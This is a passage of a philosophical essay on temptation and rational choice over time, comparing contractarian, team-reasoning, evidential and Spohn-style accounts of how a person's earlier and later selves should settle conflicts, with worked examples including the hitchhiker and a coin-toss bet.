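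A benefit to every self also doesn't pick out a single rule. Suppose the rule for the ten days exempts the first self. She then gets 1.5, the second self gets −5 instead of the −7.5 she would get if everyone indulged, and the others get 0. All ten still do better than under general indulgence. The second self will object that nobody should be exempt, but she can't say that this rule fails to benefit everyone.

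### An agreement between selves

People who would all gain from a rule can agree to follow it. Contractarians in political philosophy derive principles of justice from an agreement that people would make in a suitably described situation. In *Prudence and justice*, Bruckner claims that we can derive principles of prudence in the same way, from a hypothetical agreement that settles conflicts between a person's present preferences and her later ones.

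We can borrow Rawls's veil of ignorance and suppose that the woman doesn't know which of her ten selves she will be. If she gives each an equal chance, general indulgence is worth −5.25 to her on average and general abstinence is worth 0. Exempting the first self is worth −0.35, so she also has a reason to allow no exceptions. Over three days she would still choose abstinence, which is worth 0 compared with about −2.33 for indulgence, although the first self loses by it. An agreement of this kind selects the rule that is best for the selves on average, even if it doesn't benefit each one.

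This can reasonably be called time-neutral, because a chooser who doesn't know which self she is can't favour a self for coming early or late, and she doesn't choose from an earlier moment in the woman's life. But the tenth self knows which self she is. She can accept that she would have agreed to the rule if she hadn't known, and still ask why that should matter now. An agent who has seen the coin land tails can likewise ask why it should matter now that the policy was best by her prior.

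*Rightness as Fairness* proposes a contract between selves who exist at different times instead of one between selves who don't know who they are. As *Derivation of Morality from Prudence* summarizes the argument, a person's present and future selves can recognize that they choose some of their own interests, so they can rationally make and keep a contract across time. If the tenth self chose to care about keeping faith with the others, she would have a reason to abstain. But she would need some reason to choose that interest over her interest in the 1.5.

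Edward McClennen defends resolute choice without requiring a contract. He thinks sticking to a resolution has an advantage whenever it leads to a result the agent prefers at every point to what she would otherwise get. Thoma, in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017), illustrates this with a coffee break. Beforehand, a woman would most like to watch one episode of a TV show, then none, then two. After the first episode, she would most like to watch a second, then to stop at one, and would least like to have watched none. Afterwards she returns to her first ranking. If she is sophisticated, she foresees that she won't stop at one episode, so she watches nothing. Yet she prefers one episode to none at every moment, so all her selves would be better off if she could stick to a resolution to stop after one.

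Thoma objects that this isn't enough like cooperation between people. If the selves are separate agents, the one who has to switch off the television never made the resolution. She is like a farmer who harvests half his field, takes a break, and comes back to find that his neighbour has done the rest in the hope of getting help in return. Returning the favour might be nice, but if he doesn't care about being nice, refusing isn't irrational. If the selves are stages of one agent, the agent has changed her mind about what she wants, and a new preference normally replaces the old one. Similarly, a farmer who has promised to help his neighbour has no reason to turn up if the neighbour has since taken a dislike to him and wants to harvest alone.

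The argument works only if the selves are united enough for the later one to regard the resolution as her own, but not so united that her new preference overrides the old one. Thoma doesn't see how both could plausibly be true.

### What should the person do?

One possible answer comes from team reasoning, a theory that Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed separately to explain how groups cooperate. In their simplest case, two players each choose high or low. They get 2 each if both choose high, 1 each if both choose low, and nothing if they choose differently. High is obviously the better choice, but standard game theory can't single it out, because it requires only that each player make the best reply to the other, and low is the best reply to low. A player who reasons as a member of a team asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?", and then does her part.

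In *Putting Willpower into Decision Theory*, Gold applies this to a person's selves. A self can ask what she should do as she is now, or what the person who lives through all these moments should do. If she could ask only the first question, even crossing a road would look strange. She would walk to the middle because she predicts that a different agent, standing there a moment later, will want to go on to the other side, and she would never simply intend to cross the road.

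In an example from Gold and Sugden, Jo has two days to study for an exam on the third. Each day of study costs her 3 and adds 5 to what she gets from the exam. Her self on each day counts her own experiences double. These are the values of the four possibilities to the two selves who have to choose:

| | First day's self | Second day's self |
|---|---|---|
| Both study | 1 | 1 |
| Only the first studies | −1 | 2 |
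| Only the second studies | 2 | −1 |
| Neither studies | 0 | 0 |

Each self prefers to rest whatever the other does, but both would rather they both study than both rest. Now suppose each asks what Jo should do over the three days, and adds up her experiences without counting any of them double. Each day of study is then worth 5 − 3 = 2 to her, so she should study on both days.

Gold notices that this result comes too easily. If each self aims at Jo's total, she will study whether or not the other does, and the idea of a team does no work. It also conflicts with the common experience that nobody starts a diet unless she expects to keep it up. Gold therefore changes the exam to one that Jo passes only if she studies on both days. Two days of study are then worth 4 in total, one day is worth −3, and none is worth 0. If p is the probability that her second self will also think as a member of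 the team, her first self should study when

4p − 3(1 − p) > 0

or when p is above 3/7. Gold thinks that real temptations often feel like this. A dieter wants to fit into a dress, which no single missed dessert will achieve, so there is little point in missing the first unless she will miss enough of the others.

The ten days of indulgence are like Jo's original exam. Each day of abstinence adds 1 to the total, whatever happens on the other days, so a tenth self who aimed for the highest total would abstain. This partly meets Thoma's demand that the selves be neither wholly separate nor wholly united. The tenth self can still be tempted by the 1.5 she would gain for herself, while recognizing the rule as her own because she identifies with the person who made it.

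But she first needs a reason to identify with that person. For Bacharach, whether people reason as a team depends on how they happen to see the situation, not on any argument that they should see it that way. For Sugden, people join a team for mutual advantage, and only with some assurance that the others will do their part. The tenth self has full assurance about the other nine, but she gains nothing by joining them. Gold also doubts that reciprocity, on which Sugden's account relies, makes much sense between one person's selves.

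Gold cites psychological studies in which people who felt more connected to their later selves were more patient, and strengthening that feeling made people more patient. These studies help explain how someone might come to identify with the person she is over time, but not why she ought to. Gold accepts that giving in to temptation can be instrumentally rational for the self who does it, even though resisting is instrumentally rational for the person. Gold concludes that if giving in is wrong, it isn't because it is a poor means to the self's ends.

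In *Guard against temptation*, Gold asks how someone can be moved to carry out a plan that conflicts with what she now judges best. The earlier chapter suggests that a later self can learn from the plan what to do if she already reasons from the standpoint of the person over time, and that remembering it may prompt her to reason that way if she doesn't. A tenth self who remembers the plan but still asks only what is best for her now will indulge.

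### Selves who are alike

The ten selves have the same character and follow the same formula, so what one does is evidence of what the others will do. An evidential agent can take that evidence into account without identifying with a team or caring more about her later selves.

Suppose that each later self's probability of abstaining is higher by c if today's self abstains. The first self then expects abstaining to bring her 9 × 0.5 × c, or 4.5c, in later restraint. This exceeds the 1.5 she gives up if c is above one-third. For the sixth self, with only four days to come, c must be above three-quarters. From the seventh day on, even a perfect correlation can't make abstaining better than indulging. Knowing this, the selves may no longer choose alike. If the last four will indulge anyway, the sixth self's restraint is no evidence about what they will do, so she has no reason to abstain. The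 same reasoning then applies to each earlier self in turn, just as it did when the aim was to set an example.

The tenth self can't take her restraint as good news about the days before, because she remembers them. Suppose she has forgotten yesterday evening and hasn't yet felt any ill effects. If abstaining now is evidence that yesterday's self abstained, that news is worth 5c to her, so she should abstain if c is above 0.3. Once she remembers the evening or feels the hangover, she no longer has this reason to abstain. Similarly, an evidential agent in Newcomb's problem takes only the opaque box if she can't see what is inside it, but takes both boxes if it has been opened.

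Spohn (2003), in *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations*, defines a kind of equilibrium in which the players' acts may be correlated. In a Prisoner's Dilemma played once, joint cooperation is the best such equilibrium for both players. This result is harder to apply to two selves when the later one already knows what the earlier one did.

Spohn later went further in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, which argues that even a causal decision theorist should take one box and drink the toxin if her model represents how her own beliefs, desires and intentions cause her acts. The man in Kavka's puzzle has already won or lost his million when the time comes to drink, so his position is much like the tenth self's. If Spohn is right about him, the tenth self may also have a reason to abstain. But that reason would depend on how her decision comes about, and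 she would have it even if her other selves were nothing like her.

### Better-placed selves

If the selves can't agree as equals, perhaps some deserve more authority than others for reasons other than when they exist. In *Strategic Rationality*, Spohn proposes that an agent should rank the situations in which she may later have to decide. A situation is superior if she would be better informed in it, for example, and inferior if she would be drunk or have forgotten something. Some situations can't be ranked against each other, as may be true of youth and old age when a man's tastes change. Ordinary decision theory assumes that she will only learn things, so she can always use her later evaluations to make her plans. Under Spohn's rule, she ignores the evaluations of an inferior self and judges that self's choices from the point of view of a better-placed self.

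His example is a dinner party in the country. The guest can drive there or take a taxi. If he drives, he will have to choose at the end of the evening, after plenty of good wine, whether to drive home. Spohn assigns these values:

| Plan | By his sober judgment | By his judgment after dinner |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi both ways | −40 | −40 |
| Drive there, taxi home | −30 | −30 |
| Drive both ways | −50 | −5 |

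While sober, he thinks the best plan is to drive there and take a taxi home. But he predicts that after dinner he will think it much better to drive home, and will do so. His real choice is therefore between taking a taxi both ways (−40) and driving both ways (−50), so he takes a taxi both ways.

Spohn's ranking doesn't give the sober self any power over the drunk one. He holds that a strategy must leave each later self doing what it then judges best, and he calls this "beyond dispute", though he recognizes that McClennen disputes it. The guest pays 10 more than he would have to if his later self deferred to his sober judgment. A rule requiring that deference would go further than Spohn's. It would still be time-neutral, because it would side with the sober self for being sober, not for coming first.

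Such a rule would need a ranking that all the selves could accept. Spohn says that judgments of superiority are subjective, and his agent uses the ranking she has when she plans. The Russian nobleman may think at twenty that his older self has become a reactionary, and at sixty that his younger self was a fool. The ten indulgent selves are no easier to rank, since they are equally sober and well informed, and each favours her own day by the same amount.

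The hitchhiker's morning self is better placed than her midnight self, and this favours keeping the money. In the morning she knows everything she knew at midnight, and also that the driver brought her home. Spohn generally counts learning something as a move to a superior position. He allows that there may be exceptions for unwanted information, such as the contents of a friend's private diary, but the hitchhiker is delighted to know that she is home. If she defers to her better-informed self, she will therefore refuse to pay.

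### Whose standard makes a strategy best?

One can also defend a rule by its benefits without treating the selves as partners, using what Thoma calls a two-tier argument. The first step is to find the way of making decisions that best serves the agent. An act then counts as rational if that way of deciding leads to it. Gauthier's argument for acting on useful dispositions has this form.

Thoma objects that in cases of temptation there is no fixed standard for judging what serves the agent best. The viewer's preferences before the coffee break favor a strategy that leads her to stop after one episode, but her preferences after that episode favor one that leads her to watch two. The argument was supposed to stop her from judging each act by her present preferences, but she still uses them to judge strategies.

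Gauthier pointed out in 1997 that people often keep some of their preferences even while tempted. The viewer wants another episode now, but she would still like to stop at one tomorrow, and always resisting serves her much better than always giving in. Thoma answers that resisting every day except today would suit her better still. The viewer might reply that people who allow themselves exceptions do worse in life, but then she would want to make this exception and allow none afterwards. Instrumental rationality does not require her to treat similar cases alike.

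One can also deny that the viewer's preferences set the standard. Perhaps she wants to get her work done throughout, and the first episode makes her lose sight of how much she wants to. She then has a straightforward reason to stop, and the two-tier argument is redundant. If what she really cares about changes during the break, the original objection applies. Thoma allows one special case in between, in which her deeper concerns always rank watching nothing below watching one episode but never settle whether one or two would be better. She could then reasonably prefer either, but switching between these preferences leads her to watch nothing, so she has a reason to pick one preference and keep it.

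Chrisoula Andreou defends resoluteness more directly. As Thoma later describes her view, instrumental rationality applies to whole series of choices, and an agent shouldn't end up in a worse "appraisal category" than she could have reached, unless something unexpected happens. This requirement would apply to the viewer over time, whatever she prefers after the first episode. Thoma calls the view revisionary, since many decision theorists hold that requirements of rationality apply only to an agent at a single moment. But a critic can't argue against Andreou just by assuming that they are right.

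Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, adds that if rational agents can be resolute, paying to remove one's later options may be a needlessly roundabout way to get the benefits of self-control. She also discusses temptations that involve a risk of "impartially benevolent free riding", in which equal concern for everyone affected isn't enough to prevent free riding. Gold's cigarette example suggests how this could happen. Each cigarette does very little harm, so even a smoker who cares equally about all her selves may find that one more makes no noticeable difference.

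A defender of paying the driver has a better reply to Thoma's objection than a defender of resisting temptation has. The objection relies on preferences that change, and the hitchhiker's don't. At midnight and in the morning, she wants to be home with as much money as possible. Thoma says that changing preferences are the crucial difference between temptation and Hume's harvest, where each farmer wants the same things throughout. Thoma leaves open whether Gauthier's argument succeeds for the farmers. The two-tier argument therefore has at least a stable measure of success in the hitchhiker's case. But the probability of rescue changes, and a defender of the argument still has to specify the moment from which to calculate it.

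### The long-run view and the unanimous view

Economists have to judge whether someone with changing preferences has done well or badly. One approach is to take a long-run view of her whole life. Another is to call an outcome better only if all her selves prefer it. Thoma notes that Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari had discussed the second idea as a rule for choice by 1973, well before McClennen used it.

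Gold retells an example from the economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin that shows how the two standards differ. A man goes to the cinema every Saturday. Over the next four weeks the films are mediocre, good, great and best of all, with values of 3, 5, 8 and 13. He has to miss one of them to write a report. Each week's self counts his own film double. The cost of missing each film is then:

| Report written in | By the long-run view | Week 1 self | Week 2 self | Week 3 self | Week 4 self |
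|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Week 2 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Week 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| Week 4 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 26 |

If he is naive, he puts the report off every week and misses the best film. All four selves would rather he had written it in the first week, so this outcome is worse by both standards. If he is sophisticated, he foresees this and writes the report in the second week. By the long-run view he should have written it a week earlier. But his first self prefers the second week, since he would rather lose 5 next week than something he counts as 6 today. So neither week is better by the unanimous standard.

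A theorist who requires unanimity doesn't have to choose between the selves, but often can't reach a verdict because a single dissenting self can block it. The long-run standard always yields a verdict, but the standard itself needs a defence. O'Donoghue and Rabin's planner judges from before the first week and gives every week equal weight. If his judgment counts because he comes first, the standard is an earlier-privileged one. If it counts because he weighs all the weeks equally, the standard rests on equal concern, which a man in any of the four weeks could also have.

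The long-run view can also be mistaken about what someone cares about. Thoma mentions Andreou's example of a woman who resolves, after careful thought, to give birth without an epidural, but then asks for one during labour. Her new preference may last only a few hours, but it may reflect what she truly cares about better than her resolution did.

In the example of ten days of indulgence, the long-run standard favours abstinence however many days there are, while the unanimous standard favours it only if there are more than four. Under either standard, the tenth self can accept the verdict on the ten days and still want her 1.5. Showing that a life went better therefore doesn't show that each self had a reason to do her part in it.

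### What the rescued self gains

When she gets home, the hitchhiker is in some ways like the tenth self. She benefits greatly from being someone who pays, because that is probably why the driver stopped, but by then paying only makes her $1,000 poorer. If the driver is never wrong, a woman who follows the rule of paying gets home with $999,000 in value, while a woman who doesn't follow it stays in the desert.

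The tenth self can benefit from what other selves did even if she breaks the rule, whereas the hitchhiker benefited from a prediction about her own act. If the driver predicts perfectly, no self ever free-rides by getting the rescue and keeping the money. This makes it harder for the hitchhiker to say that the rule has already given her everything it can whether or not she follows it. But on her doorstep she can still see that she is home and that paying will leave her with less. Someone who thinks she should consider only what follows from her act will say that the rule was good for her and that she should now break it.

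With a fallible driver, the rule doesn't even benefit every self she might become. Suppose that he is wrong one time in ten, and that on those occasions he would have been wrong about her whichever rule she followed. Nine times in ten, the rule gets her home and she gains $999,000. In the remaining case he leaves her in the desert because he wrongly expects her to keep her money, although he would have rescued her if she had been someone who keeps it. The self in that position loses $1,000,000 by the rule. Before the driver decides, its average value is

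0.9 × $999,000 − 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $799,100

which is the same advantage that the plan of paying had at midnight.

So a defender of the rule will have to appeal to the total benefit rather than the benefit to each self. In the ten-day case, the total is a simple sum because each act's outcome is certain. In the hitchhiker's case, the total depends on the chance of rescue, which is different at midnight and in the morning. Her selves can therefore all agree to maximize her lifetime total and still disagree about whether she should pay.

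The coin toss is a harder case than the hitchhiker for anyone who justifies the rule by its benefit to all of one's selves. The hitchhiker was rescued because she follows the rule. But once the coin has landed tails and the agent is asked for her $1, none of her selves will collect the $2. The only self who would have gained is the one who would have seen heads, and giving her any weight already means taking the earlier self's point of view.
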